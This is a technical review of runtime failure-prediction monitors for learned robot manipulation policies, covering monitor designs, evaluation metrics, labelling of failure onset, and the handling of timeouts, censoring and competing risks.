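# Failure prediction monitors for learned robot policies: calibration, changing failure rates, decision value and tests on later data

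## Learned manipulation policies and the monitors that watch them

A failure monitor is a program that runs alongside a robot's control software, scores the current task's risk of failure, and raises an alarm when the risk looks too high. The robots discussed here handle objects, with tasks such as folding towels, stacking blocks and pushing chairs under tables. They are controlled by a learned manipulation policy, a neural network that turns camera images and readings of the robot's own position into movement commands. The policy learns its behaviour from recorded examples, so engineers cannot tell in advance where it will fail. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that general-purpose policies have success rates as high as 80 to 90 percent on tasks from their training, and 30 to 60 percent on new ones.

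*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) places monitoring late in its ordering of robot safety measures. Monitoring acts during physical execution, after any checks on the plan and any limits on the actions that the policy may propose.

### What happens in one attempt

Most manipulation policies come from imitation learning. People perform a task many times, and training adjusts a network until its output resembles what they did. The number of demonstrations can be modest. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, trained one policy on 200 demonstrations of pushing a T-shaped block to a target, and another on 15 human videos of tucking a chair under a table. To build a vision-language-action model (VLA), developers take a large network that already relates images to text, add an output stage for robot actions, and train the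 whole model on robot data from a wide range of tasks. Because a VLA also takes a written instruction, the same model can attempt many tasks, including some that its robot data didn't cover.

Most of these policies output actions in chunks. At each decision, the policy predicts the next *h* actions, the robot executes the first *k*, and the policy then takes in new images and predicts *h* more. In Agia's experiments, *h* was 16 and *k* was 4 or 8. The robot never executes the rest of the old chunk, but those actions cover the same time steps as the start of the new chunk, and several monitors use this overlap.

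A rollout is one attempt at a task, from reset to end. A person or simulator sets out the objects, and the robot repeatedly looks, plans and moves until it succeeds or visibly fails, an operator stops it, or time runs out. Success needs an explicit test. For the T-shaped block, Agia required more than 90 percent overlap with the target within 300 steps. In a box-closing task, the robot had 24 seconds to shut three lids.

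Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, attribute the same policy's success on one attempt and failure on the next to the starting conditions, chance in how the world responds, and chance in the policy's own output. Many current policies generate a chunk of actions by starting from random numbers and refining them, so identical images can yield different plans. This randomness is deliberate, because human demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, and a policy that averaged the two would steer into it.

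Small errors then compound. A slightly misplaced grasp produces a camera view slightly unlike the training data, which makes the next chunk of actions slightly worse, and the cycle repeats. Agia adds that VLAs remain sensitive to an object's shape and position, to lighting, and even to the wording of the instruction. The resulting failures vary a good deal even on an easy task. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows a single policy failing in six ways at putting a square part onto a peg: the part slipped from the gripper early or late, ended up tilted on the peg in one of three ways, or was never picked up.

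### From signal to alarm

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the policy in that peg task plans 16 steps, executes 8 before planning again, and has 160 steps in all, so it plans at most 20 times. Each time the policy plans, the monitor reads a signal, such as the camera image, the policy's internal activations or the planned actions, and reduces it to a score, one number that should be higher when failure is more likely. The score stays at 0.2 while the arm approaches and grips the part. At the sixth plan the part starts to slip and the score rises to 0.5, then to 0.7 at the seventh.

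A single high score can be harmless, so most monitors combine scores over time. Suppose this monitor adds up the latest three scores. The sum is 0.6 through the fifth plan, 0.9 at the sixth and 1.4 at the seventh. With a threshold of 1.2, the alarm comes at the seventh plan, 48 steps into the rollout. Developers usually set the threshold using held-out successful rollouts, so that few successes would cross it. Conformal prediction is the standard method for this. The threshold can be constant or change during the rollout.

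Römer and colleagues compared a sliding window like this one with two other ways of aggregating scores. Summing every score since the start could raise accuracy but delayed the alarms. It worked largely because failed rollouts last longer and so accumulate higher totals. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect of length across published test sets. The other method, using only the current score, set off false alarms in most successful rollouts.

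The response to an alarm is a separate design decision. In Gu and colleagues' setting, the robot aborts the task or a person takes over. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses alarms during further training in simulation, to stop rollouts that look likely to fail and start new ones. A false alarm during this training wastes a simulated attempt, while one on a real robot interrupts work that was going well.

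### What the scores measure

**Disagreement between plans.** *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduces Sentinel, a monitor based on the expectation that two plans for the same moment should roughly agree. Its score, STAC, compares batches of plans because a policy that is working well may sample "left" and then "right", which would make a comparison of single plans misleading. At each planning step, STAC samples 32 or 256 plans, depending on the task, and computes a statistical distance *D* between the old batch and the new one over the steps that both cover. The running score after *j* replans is the sum *D*₁ + … + *D*ⱼ.

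STAC misses failures in which the robot's plans stay consistent, such as when it stalls or smoothly puts an object in the wrong place. To catch these failures, Sentinel adds a second detector, a vision-language model that receives the video so far, the task description, the elapsed time and the time limit, and classifies the attempt as on track or failing. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is acceptable for a stalled robot but too slow to help with a slipping part. Agia states that Sentinel aims to detect failures as they occur, which is a more modest goal than predicting them.

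Drawing dozens of plans from a large VLA takes a lot of computation. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) found in *VLA-FAIL* that monitors drawing 32 samples could not keep up in real time. They proposed a monitor that needs less computation because it compares only the plans the policy already produces. It divides the mismatch between plans by the speed of the planned motion, because the same mismatch matters more in slow, precise work.

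FIPER, a monitor by Römer and colleagues, combines a novelty score with a scatter score. The novelty score uses two small networks that both receive the policy's internal encoding of the latest images. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained on successful rollouts to copy its output. The score is the distance between the two outputs, which grows when the input is unfamiliar. The scatter score comes from a batch of sampled action chunks. For each future step, FIPER sorts the sampled actions into bins and computes their entropy, then sums over the steps. Entropy suits this purpose better than variance because it stays low when the samples form a few tight clusters. If half the samples grasp from the side and half from above, the variance is large even though either plan would work.

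FIPER scores how unfamiliar the scene is and how scattered the policy's plans are, and sums each score over its own window. It raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds, on the reasoning that policies often succeed in unfamiliar scenes and that plans are also scattered at times in successful rollouts.

**Unlikely observations.** Xu and colleagues' framework, FAIL-Detect, learns scores from successful runs alone and accepts many different ones. Their own proposed score, logpZO, uses a flow model, a network that learns to transform observations from successful runs into standard Gaussian noise. The score is an observation's squared distance from the centre of that noise, which tends to be larger for strange observations than for familiar ones. Gu and colleagues object to this approach for VLAs because these models are routinely given new tasks, so an unfamiliar scene is weak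 evidence of failure.

SAFE, the monitor of Gu and colleagues, reads the activations in the last layer of a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, before they are converted into actions, and passes them to a probe of one or two layers. One version of the probe scores each moment separately and adds up the scores. The other is a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier moments. Both are trained on successful and failed rollouts with one label each, so every moment of a failed rollout counts as failing, even those before anything went wrong. When Gu and colleagues plotted activations from ten tasks in two dimensions, failing moments from different tasks fell in the same region, and one rollout moved into that region after the robot dropped a pot. Such a plot is only suggestive, so they also tested the probe on tasks left out of its training.

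**Emitted actions.** ActProbe needs neither images nor activations. Huang and colleagues compute two numbers from each new chunk:

- temporal consistency error, the mean squared difference between the old and new plans over the steps they share;
- action chunk magnitude, the square root of the sum of squares of every number in the chunk, which picks up oversized corrections.

A network of about 24,000 parameters turns these into a failure probability, and the monitor compares the highest probability so far with a fixed threshold. The network also receives the fraction of the time limit that has elapsed and an encoding of the task description, so "actions alone" is a slight overstatement.

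**Forecasts from a world model.** Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Foresight* that a single image is ambiguous. An object resting on the table is normal before a grasp, a bad sign after a command to lift, and correct after a placement. Their monitor feeds recent images and the planned chunk of actions into a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change under given actions. The world model predicts a compressed description of the scene rather than pixels. A second network takes the sequence of predictions so far and outputs the score. The monitor learns from labelled rollouts which sequences of predictions go with failure, and does not check the predictions against what then happens. World models are slow to run, and Zhang and colleagues warn that this may rule out fast, reactive tasks.

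The practical differences come down to what a team must collect and what it can reach inside the policy.

| Monitor | Needs failed rollouts for training | Needs from the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel (STAC) | No | Many sampled plans at each step |
| FIPER | No | Its image encoder, and many sampled plans |
| FAIL-Detect (logpZO) | No | The encoded images and robot state it receives |
| SAFE | Yes | Last-layer activations |
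| ActProbe | Yes | The plans it emits |
| Foresight | Yes | The plans it emits, plus camera images |

Römer and colleagues avoid failure data because producing failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and because no collection would cover every way of failing. As a result, they can use successes to bound false alarms, but bounding missed failures would require failure data. Access to the model is a harder constraint than data, because a team cannot use SAFE on a VLA whose weights the vendor keeps closed, however many labelled rollouts the team has.

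### Counting right and wrong alarms

Agia ran STAC on 20 attempts by a real robot to push a chair under a table, ten of which had failed. An alarm on a failed attempt counts as a true positive.

| | Rollout failed | Rollout succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 (true positives) | 1 (false positive) | 9 |
| No alarm | 2 (false negatives) | 9 (true negatives) | 11 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 20 |

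The basic rates all come from these counts:

- True-positive rate (TPR), the share of failures that drew an alarm: 8/10 = 0.80.
- False-positive rate (FPR), the share of successes that drew an alarm: 1/10 = 0.10.
- Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarmed rollouts that failed: 8/9, or about 0.89.
- Prevalence, the share of all rollouts that failed: 10/20 = 0.50.
- Balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and one minus the FPR: (0.80 + 0.90)/2 = 0.85.

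Balanced accuracy is used because plain accuracy can be high even for a monitor that misses every failure. If one rollout in ten fails, a monitor that never raises an alarm has an accuracy of 90 percent but a balanced accuracy of 0.50. With only ten failures, this experiment is too small to distinguish a mediocre TPR from an excellent one, since the exact 95 percent confidence interval for detecting 8 out of 10 runs from about 0.44 to 0.97.

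A table like this reports results at one threshold. Lowering the threshold can raise the TPR and the FPR but cannot reduce either. Changing the alarm rule can have a similar effect. FIPER normally raises an alarm only when both of its scores are high. With thresholds that varied over time, this rule raised alarms on 91 percent of failures and 35 percent of successes, averaged over five tasks. A variant that required only one high score raised alarms on all of the failures and 95 percent of the successes.

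AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. The chair experiment has 10 × 10 = 100 such pairs. If the only score were "alarm" or "no alarm", the failure would score higher in 8 × 9 = 72 pairs and tie in 26, for an AUROC of (72 + 13)/100 = 0.85. With a yes-or-no score, AUROC always equals balanced accuracy. Continuous scores break most of the ties, and the two measures then usually differ. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, give each rollout its highest score at any moment and compute AUROC from those maxima.

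The counts also depend on how late an alarm can come and still be credited. Agia and colleagues count a true positive if the alarm comes at any point in a failed rollout, so an alarm long after the chair has swung out of reach counts the same as one early enough to save the attempt.

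## What the monitor predicts: failure, onset and time horizon

Papers use "failure prediction" for at least four different targets, and the same alarm can be right under one and wrong under another. For example, if an alarm comes after a chair has swung out of the robot's reach, whether it is correct depends on what the monitor is meant to predict.

### Four targets for one dropped cup

In a hypothetical rollout with steps numbered 0 to 200, a robot holds a cup loosely. The cup starts to slip at step 60 and hits the table at step 75, and the robot keeps moving without recovering it until time runs out at step 200. A firmer grip would save the cup only if applied by step 66. *Y* = 1 denotes a rollout that ends in failure, *s* is the failure onset (60), *f* is the failure event (75), and *r* is the last step at which the response, here a firmer grip, still works (66). The horizon *K* is 20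 steps.

| Target | The label at step *t* is 1 when | Steps labelled 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcome | *Y* = 1 | 0–200 |
| Failure within *K* steps | *Y* = 1 and 0 ≤ *f* − *t* ≤ *K* | 55–75 |
| Failure under way | *t* ≥ *s* and the robot has not recovered | 60–200 |
| Failure still preventable | *Y* = 1 and *t* ≤ *r* | 0–66 |

An alarm at step 30 is correct about the outcome and early enough to help, but nothing has gone wrong yet and nothing will within the next 20 steps. An alarm at step 70 is correct under every target except prevention, because it is too late to save the cup. By step 120, anyone in the room can see the failure, so an alarm adds no information.

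The horizon target also depends on which event the team logs as *f*. If the software misses the impact and records the timeout instead, the steps labeled positive become 180–200, when the cup has already been lying on the table for more than a hundred steps.

The onset also differs from the last step at which an alarm could still prevent the failure. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, count a detection as early only if the first alarm comes at or before the onset. An alarm at step 63 is late by that rule, although it would have saved the cup. With a fast-moving object, the last useful step can come before the onset, so an alarm just before the visible mistake comes too late to prevent the failure.

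### What the training labels teach

A monitor that learns from failed rollouts needs a label at each step, and that label need not match the target on which its designers later test it. For the cup, with a window of 10 steps, the usual conventions give:

| Convention | Label 1 | Label 0 | Left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole failed rollout | 0–200 | – | – |
| Only steps up to onset | 0–60 | – | 61–200 |
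| Window ending at onset | 50–60 | 0–49 | 61–200 |
| From onset onwards | 60–200 | 0–59 | – |
| Rising with time | 0.30 at the slip, 0.375 at the impact, 1 at the end | – | – |

SAFE labels every step of a failed rollout as a failure. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) call this label noise, since most steps before a failure look like steps from a success. They plotted the internal activations of two VLAs, OpenVLA and π₀, in two dimensions. With whole-rollout labels, the failed and successful steps overlapped heavily. They separated much better when the steps before failure onset were relabelled as successes.

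The objection is sound if the monitor is meant to detect a failure under way. If it is meant to predict the final outcome, the label 1 is correct at step 10, and a monitor that cannot distinguish this step from one in a successful rollout should learn the failure rate among rollouts that look like this. The bigger problem is that 140 of the 201 positive steps in the cup example come after the onset, so the monitor may mostly learn to recognise a cup lying on a table.

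Podolinsky and colleagues therefore train only on steps up to the onset. They drop the later steps rather than label them 0, because those steps show a failed rollout and a 0 would contradict the other examples. A monitor trained this way has to rely on whatever precedes the slip, such as a poor grip, and in their experiments it gave earlier alarms on most sets of unseen tasks. Step 0 of a failed rollout is still labeled 1, even though it may contain no sign of the coming failure.

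A window label treats the early steps of a failed rollout as normal and concentrates on signs that trouble is close. It depends heavily on the onset time: Podolinsky and colleagues tried a window of about 2.4 seconds, so an onset marked three seconds late would put every positive label in the wrong place. Labels from the onset onwards are more forgiving, but a monitor trained on them learns to recognise a failure in progress. It will warn ahead of time only if the signs begin before the annotator noticed them. (The version that Podolinsky and colleagues tested starts one window before the onset.)

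*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses labels that rise with time instead of onset labels. In a failed rollout of *T* steps, numbered from 0, the label at step *t* is *t*/(*T* − 1), and in a successful rollout it is always 0. Early steps that look normal therefore get a low risk. But the slope depends on when the rollout ended, not when the mistake happened. If a failed rollout runs to its time limit, a slip at step 60 gets a label of about 0.3 when the limit is 200 steps and about 0.6 when it is 100.

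ReAP computes two scores, and either can raise the alarm. A detector scores the current camera images. A predictor takes the detector's compressed description of the scene and the planned actions, forecasts the description 10 steps ahead (one step for OpenVLA, which plans a single action at a time), and feeds the forecast to the detector's scoring layer. The predictor's score is not a probability of failing within 10 steps, because the training labels are still the rising ones. The planned actions do matter to the prediction. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with actions from another rollout of the same task, the predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 0.764 to 0.665.

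They also compared rising labels with whole-rollout labels, using OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, a simulated benchmark of ten long tasks. Alarm time is the average position of the first alarm in failed rollouts, as a percentage of the rollout. Missed failures count as 100 percent.

| Monitor | Labels | Balanced accuracy | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, simpler probe | Whole rollout | 0.797 | 93% |
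| SAFE, simpler probe | Rising | 0.687 | 64% |
| ReAP, detector only | Whole rollout | 0.669 | 95% |
| ReAP, detector only | Rising | 0.744 | 45% |

Training on rising labels makes both detectors raise alarms earlier, but it makes ReAP's more accurate and SAFE less accurate. Liu and colleagues used these labels for SAFE in their main comparison, where the complete ReAP monitor reached a balanced accuracy of 0.770. That was higher than SAFE's accuracy with the rising labels but not with its original labels, though with the original labels SAFE's alarms came when the rollout was nearly over.

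Hide-and-Seek, the monitor of Park and colleagues, also needs only outcome labels. Training pushes the highest score in each failed rollout above the highest score in successful ones. It also finds the sharpest rise in score in each failed rollout, treats it as the onset, and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it. For OpenVLA, the sharpest rise came on average 42 percent of the way through the rollout and the annotated onset came at 40 percent, though averages this close can hide large errors in single rollouts. On unseen tasks, Hide-and-Seek's alarms came before the annotated onset by 2 percent of the rollout's length, while alarms from SAFE's simpler probe came 27 percent after it. Both figures exclude missed failures.

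Marking failure onsets by hand means going through each video frame by frame. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) reduce this work in *FailureSpot* by starting with rough labels that need no hand annotation. At each step, they compute the mismatch between the old plan and the new one, the average size of all planned actions, and the average size of the actions about to be executed. They add to each of these its own moving average, then combine the results into one number between 0 and 1. They train a small network to predict this number from the policy's activations. They then hand-label the rollouts on which the network's step-by-step probabilities are least certain, and train the network further. They labelled 15 percent of the rollouts by hand, fewer than 25 per policy.

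For π₀ on unseen tasks, the better version of FailureSpot reached a step-level AUROC of 0.905, against 0.766 for SAFE. For OpenVLA it did no better than SAFE (0.665 against 0.677). The π₀ result depends mostly on the hand labels. The rough labels alone gave an average AUROC of 0.337 for π₀, which is worse than guessing, probably because the rough label rises with large, inconsistent actions, while π₀ tends to fail by steadily repeating the same useless grasp. Even so, pre-training on the rough labels raised AUROC on unseen tasks from 0.618 to 0.783 when the hand labels were chosen at random.

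### The last moment at which an alarm helps

None of these labels records when it became too late to act. In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) measure that moment by experiment. Their robot arm carries an object on a flat tray at full joint speed, and a run fails if the object falls off. After a failure, they replay the motion and trigger an emergency stop halfway to the fall. If the object stays on, they try a later stop, and if it falls, an earlier one. They keep halving the interval until they find *t*_stop, the last step at which a stop keeps the object on the tray.

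The search assumes that if a stop works at one step, every earlier stop would work too. That is plausible but not certain, since a hard stop at peak speed might itself throw the object off. The result also holds only for this response, and a gentler slowdown would have a different deadline. Each trial on a real robot also requires resetting the scene by hand, which is why the team collected 5,775 simulated runs but only 254 real ones.

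The training label rises smoothly to 0.5 at *t*_stop and to 1 at the fall, and the monitor raises an alarm when its predicted risk reaches 0.5. Shangguan and colleagues count an alarm on a failing run as a true positive if it comes in time and as a false positive if it comes late. An alarm on a successful run also counts as a false positive.

Penalising late alarms is right, but counting them as false positives changes what the usual measures mean. Suppose ten runs fail, and the monitor warns in time on six, warns late on three and misses one. Recall, the share of failures detected, leaves out the late alarms and comes to 6/7, or 0.86, although only six of the ten failures were flagged in time. Precision is 6/9, or 0.67, even if the monitor raises no alarms during successful runs. Counting late alarms as missed failures would give a true-positive rate of 0.60, and the false-positive rate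 would then describe only successful runs.

This matters little in the published results, because precision was so high that few alarms can have been late. The best version in simulation had precision and recall of 0.995, and the best real-world version had precision of 0.944 and recall of 0.985. The team's ten variants of FAIL-Detect, the monitor trained only on successes, raised alarms on every run.

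Shangguan and colleagues also report how far toward *t*_stop a run had got when a correct alarm came, with 1.0 as the ideal. The two versions scored 0.923 and 0.932. The measure discourages needless early stops, but a monitor with a perfect score would leave no time for camera or controller delays. In one real run, the object would have fallen 0.86 seconds into a 1.2-second motion. The robot slowed as the predicted risk rose and finished safely in 1.3 seconds, whereas moving slowly throughout would have taken at least 1.8 seconds.

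### Ranking steps and counting alarms

Many of these monitors produce a score at every step, but the robot's operator has to deal with alarms. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) measured both the scores and the alarms and got very different results.

They ran OpenVLA on five LIBERO-10 tasks, 20 times each, for 100 episodes (rollouts) per condition. The four conditions were unaltered images (clean), images partly covered by a black rectangle (occluded), shifted images, and images with altered colours. OpenVLA succeeded in 57 clean episodes and 17 occluded ones. It never failed with altered colours, which is hard to reconcile with its 43 failures on clean images from the same starting states.

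They recorded the activations at one layer of the network at each step and fitted a logistic regression probe to the horizon label on the occluded runs. The label was 1 for steps at most *K* before the logged failure, and 0 for steps more than 3*K* before a failure and for all steps from successful runs. They left out the steps in between.

The probe at layer 16 distinguished the last 15 steps before a failure from other steps in failed occluded episodes with an AUROC of 0.972. A baseline that measured how much the actions changed when the image jittered slightly scored 0.496, no better than chance. On failed episodes with shifted images, the same probe scored 0.689 without refitting.

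The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) was much lower, at 0.352. AUPRC is roughly the share of flagged steps that are close to failure, averaged over thresholds. A random ranking would have an AUPRC equal to the share of positive steps, probably a few percent here, so 0.352 is far above chance. Still, about two in three flagged steps fell outside the window, because far more steps lie outside it than inside.

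Mahato and Ren then turned the scores into warnings. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on clean runs, started a warning after two crossings in a row, kept it on for three steps and blocked new warnings for the next five steps. During a warning, the robot executed a do-nothing action. The layer-16 probe produced 3.32 separate warnings per clean episode, the fewest of the six probes they tried.

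The two results are compatible. The AUROC compares steps within failed episodes, so it doesn't measure how high the scores get in successful ones. A brief peak is enough to trigger an alarm, and a long rollout has hundreds of steps in which one can occur. If each step had a 1 percent chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, 98 percent of 380-step rollouts would contain at least one crossing. Scores at neighbouring steps move together, so the real share would be lower, but a small step-level error rate can still mean an alarm in most rollouts.

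FailureSpot shows a similar gap between results for steps and whole rollouts. For OpenVLA on the tasks used in training, the simpler version of FailureSpot had an AUROC of 0.745 over steps but only 0.506, barely above chance, over whole rollouts.

The 3.32 figure, however, may well include correct warnings, because "clean" refers to the images and 43 of the 100 clean baseline episodes failed. It is therefore not a false-alarm rate. Mahato and Ren also took the threshold from the same runs on which they counted the warnings. Because the threshold is the 95th percentile, 5 percent of steps exceed it however good the probe is. The reported warning times imply episodes of about 380 steps, so about 19 steps per episode were above the threshold. Much of the noise therefore comes from setting the threshold per step when it should have been set to control alarms per rollout.

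The 0.972 probably overstates the probe's performance as well. The runs for fitting and testing share their tasks, starting states and random seed, so the probe may partly recognise episodes similar to those it was fitted on. Mahato and Ren fitted it with *K* = 20 and tested it with *K* = 15. The failure times come from automatic rules for grasping the wrong object, dropping an object or making too little progress over 25 steps, with the timeout as a fallback, and nobody checked them. Mahato and Ren disclose all this and claim only that the activations separate the labelled steps in hindsight.

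A horizon target can easily make lead times misleading. On occluded episodes with the do-nothing response, the layer-16 probe gave about ten warnings per episode, with a lead time of 182 steps. The probe's positive training labels covered only the last 20 steps before failure, so a warning 182 steps ahead is a false positive under its own target.

### When the label itself is in doubt

Suppose an object starts to slip, but the robot tightens its grip at step 64 and finishes the task. An alarm at step 62 correctly detects a failure under way, even though it is wrong about the outcome. Ma and colleagues label the steps from the deviation until the recovery as 1, even though the rollout succeeds. Mahato and Ren delete the event if the episode later succeeds, so two identical slips get different labels if only one of the episodes succeeds. *FailPatch* (2026) uses a prompt that labels a success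 as unreliable if it contains a failed grasp, a long stall or a retry. For a monitor that hands control to a person, keeping these rollouts as a separate group seems best, since an operator would want some of the "false" alarms on them.

**Partial success.** PREFAIL counts a run as successful if the object shifts or turns but stays on the tray. That criterion suits a warehouse carton better than a full cup, which could spill. One of ReAP's real-robot tasks is to put four cubes into a container, and a single success-or-failure label cannot distinguish a rollout that placed three cubes from one that placed none. When a robot behaves sensibly but runs out of time, Podolinsky and colleagues place the failure at the end of the rollout, so an alarm at any point counts as early.

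**Disputed onsets.** One annotator may date the cup's failure to step 60, when it slips, and another to, say, step 45, when the fingers close badly. FailPatch uses the earliest visible mistake, which favours step 45. In *WorldFailBench* (2026), two experts identify the stage with the earliest decisive event, with a third consulted if they disagree, and they can record "unknown". The dispute affects some labels more than others. Ten-step windows ending at steps 45 and 60 share no steps, whereas labels from the onset onwards differ on only 15 of 201 steps.

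*RoboGaze* (2026) reports how well annotators agreed about failures in 914 robot videos generated by world models, each annotated twice. Agreement on whether a clip contained a failure was fairly good, with a kappa of 0.74 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). For the time span of a failure, the overlap between two annotators' spans divided by their combined extent averaged 0.61. If the spans are equally long, that means they are offset by about a quarter of their length. Overlap fell to 0.50 in clips longer than 80 seconds, which suggests that failures in long tasks are harder to time consistently, although generated videos may be harder to judge than real ones.

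Several studies use a model to label the onset of a failure, meaning when it begins. Podolinsky and colleagues had Gemini mark onsets from video, for about one cent per failed rollout. Park and colleagues measured alarm timing against onsets from GPT-5.2. Liu and colleagues used onsets from a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, as an approximate reference for alarm timing, but not for training or setting thresholds. In *RoboFailAtlas* (2026), Gemini's labels had 82.2 percent agreement with a human reference, compared with 92.5 percent agreement between people, but those labels cover the type and outcome of a failure, not its timing.

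Random errors in such onsets mostly add noise to the results, but a consistent bias is worse. If the model tends to mark onsets two seconds late, every monitor tested against them will appear to warn two seconds earlier than it does, and a monitor trained on them will learn the same delay. Podolinsky and colleagues use Gemini's onsets for training, for setting thresholds and for testing, so their test could not reveal such a bias. Comparing Gemini's onsets with a few dozen marked by people who had not seen its answers would reveal it.

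## Success, timeouts and operator stops: when a failure cannot be observed

So far we have assumed that every labeled rollout ran long enough to show its outcome. But if an operator stops the robot at step 90 with the cup still in its gripper, nobody can know what would have happened next. The cup could have slipped at step 95 or reached the shelf at step 120. This rollout is censored, which means that observation ended before anyone could see the outcome.

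Now suppose the robot placed the cup on the shelf at step 90. It can no longer drop the cup in that rollout, so the outcome is known. Success is a competing outcome, an event after which the failure in question can no longer occur.

The two cases are easy to confuse because in both, the log shows 90 steps without a drop. *Competing Risks* (2025), a study of risk models and fairness, calls it common but flawed to treat competing outcomes as censoring. This mistake can double an estimated failure rate.

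### How a rollout can end

Whether an ending counts as a failure, a competing outcome or censoring depends on what the monitor predicts. The table covers two targets.

| How the rollout ended | Target: the robot drops the object | Target: the task is not completed |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Competing outcome | Competing outcome |
| Drop without recovery | Failure | Failure |
| Collision that ends the rollout | Competing outcome | Failure |
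| Real deadline, after which the robot halts | Competing outcome | Failure |
| Arbitrary time cap | Censored | Censored |
| Operator stop before any failure | Censored | Censored |
| Hardware fault unrelated to the policy | Censored | Censored |
| Stop triggered by the monitor | Censored | Censored |

How to classify a hardware fault or an operator stop depends on its cause. A loose network cable has nothing to do with the policy, but a motor that overheats because the policy keeps pressing the gripper into the table is a policy failure. Operators also stop robots for different reasons. If the cup is already on the floor, the rollout is an observed failure and the stop only ends the recording. If the shift is over, the rollout is censored for a reason unrelated to the robot's behaviour. If the arm is swinging towards a glass, the rollout is also censored, but the reason for the stop is evidence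 about what would have happened. A log that uses a single "stopped" code for all three cases loses these distinctions.

If a monitor predicts failure within 20 steps and an operator stops a rollout at step 90, the labels for steps 0 to 70 are still known, because no failure followed any of them within 20 steps. Only the labels for steps 71 to 90 are censored, and training should leave those steps out. *SafeLoop* (2026), which predicts hazards such as dropping an object or knocking one over, sets the time to the hazard to infinity when none occurs. This is correct for a rollout that ended in success, but if an operator stopped the rollout, it would label the final steps as safe when their outcome is unknown and danger was most likely.

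### When a timeout is a failure

If finishing late is worthless, for example because the conveyor has carried the box away, a timeout is a failure that occurs at the time limit. But many time limits exist only because the experiment had to end at some point. A robot still making progress at such a limit has neither succeeded nor failed.

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) treats timeouts and ordinary operator stops as censoring. The benchmark compares four policies at moving spoons, towels, scissors and batteries between bins, with a limit of 30 seconds per item. People take about 2.7 seconds. Safety stops count as hard failures, as do items lost outside the workspace and items dropped and not picked up by the end.

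Whether timeouts count as failures matters a lot here, because 64 to 89 percent of episodes timed out, depending on the policy. Only 3.5 to 5.7 percent of attempts to move an item ended with the item outside the workspace. A monitor trained with timeouts as failures would mostly learn to recognise slow work. The time limit also affects which of the four policies looks best. ACT was ahead at short limits, but two others overtook it at longer ones.

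*VLA-Scope* (2026) instead counts any rollout that uses up its 220 actions as a failure. In one such rollout, the robot hardly moved from about step 68 to step 180. Calling that a failure is reasonable, since more time would probably not have helped. But the rule would also fail a robot that was lowering the object into place at step 220.

A team that is unsure about its time limit can rerun some of the timed-out rollouts from the same starting conditions with twice the time. If most of them finish, the timeouts recorded as failures were largely slow successes. The team can also define failure as "not finished within 220 actions", which makes every timeout an observed failure. This definition is legitimate, but the monitor's probabilities then apply only to that limit.

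### Hazards and cumulative incidence

Once success, drops and other endings have separate codes, the next step is to estimate how often each one happens. Divide the rollout into intervals. The risk set is the group of rollouts still running at the start of an interval. For each type of ending *r*, the hazard is the share of the risk set that ends that way during the interval:

λᵣ(*t*) = Pr(*T* = *t*, *R* = *r* | *T* ≥ *t*)

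Here *T* is the interval in which the rollout ends and *R* is how it ends. The probability of still running after interval *t* is *S*(*t*), the product of one minus the sum of all the hazards over every interval up to *t*. The cumulative incidence, the probability that a rollout has ended in way *r* by interval *t*, is

*F*ᵣ(*t*) = *S*(0)λᵣ(1) + *S*(1)λᵣ(2) + … + *S*(*t* − 1)λᵣ(*t*), with *S*(0) = 1.

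Each term is the chance of getting as far as an interval multiplied by the chance of ending that way in it.

Take 100 rollouts that all end in success or a drop within three intervals.

| Interval | Running at start | Successes | Drops | Drop hazard | Contribution to cumulative incidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 0.100 | 1.00 × 0.100 = 0.10 |
| 2 | 70 | 40 | 10 | 0.143 | 0.70 × 0.143 = 0.10 |
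| 3 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.500 | 0.20 × 0.500 = 0.10 |

The cumulative incidence of drops is 0.30, which matches the 30 drops in 100 rollouts.

A Kaplan–Meier estimate, the standard method for censored data, multiplies the shares that avoided the event in each interval. If the analyst enters successes as censored, the estimated probability of avoiding a drop is 0.900 × 0.857 × 0.500 = 0.386, so the failure probability is about 61 percent. The same method applied to success, with drops as censored, gives a success probability of 83 percent, and the two probabilities add up to 144 percent.

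The 61 percent is the chance of a drop in a hypothetical case where success doesn't end the rollout and robots that have finished keep carrying cups, at the same risk as those still trying.

The size of the error also varies with the task. Suppose two tasks both have a drop hazard of 0.10 in each of ten intervals, but the success hazard is 0.30 in the easy task and 0.05 in the hard one. Kaplan–Meier with successes treated as censored estimates a 65 percent probability of a drop for both tasks. The true share of rollouts that end in a drop is 25 percent for the easy task and 54 percent for the hard one.

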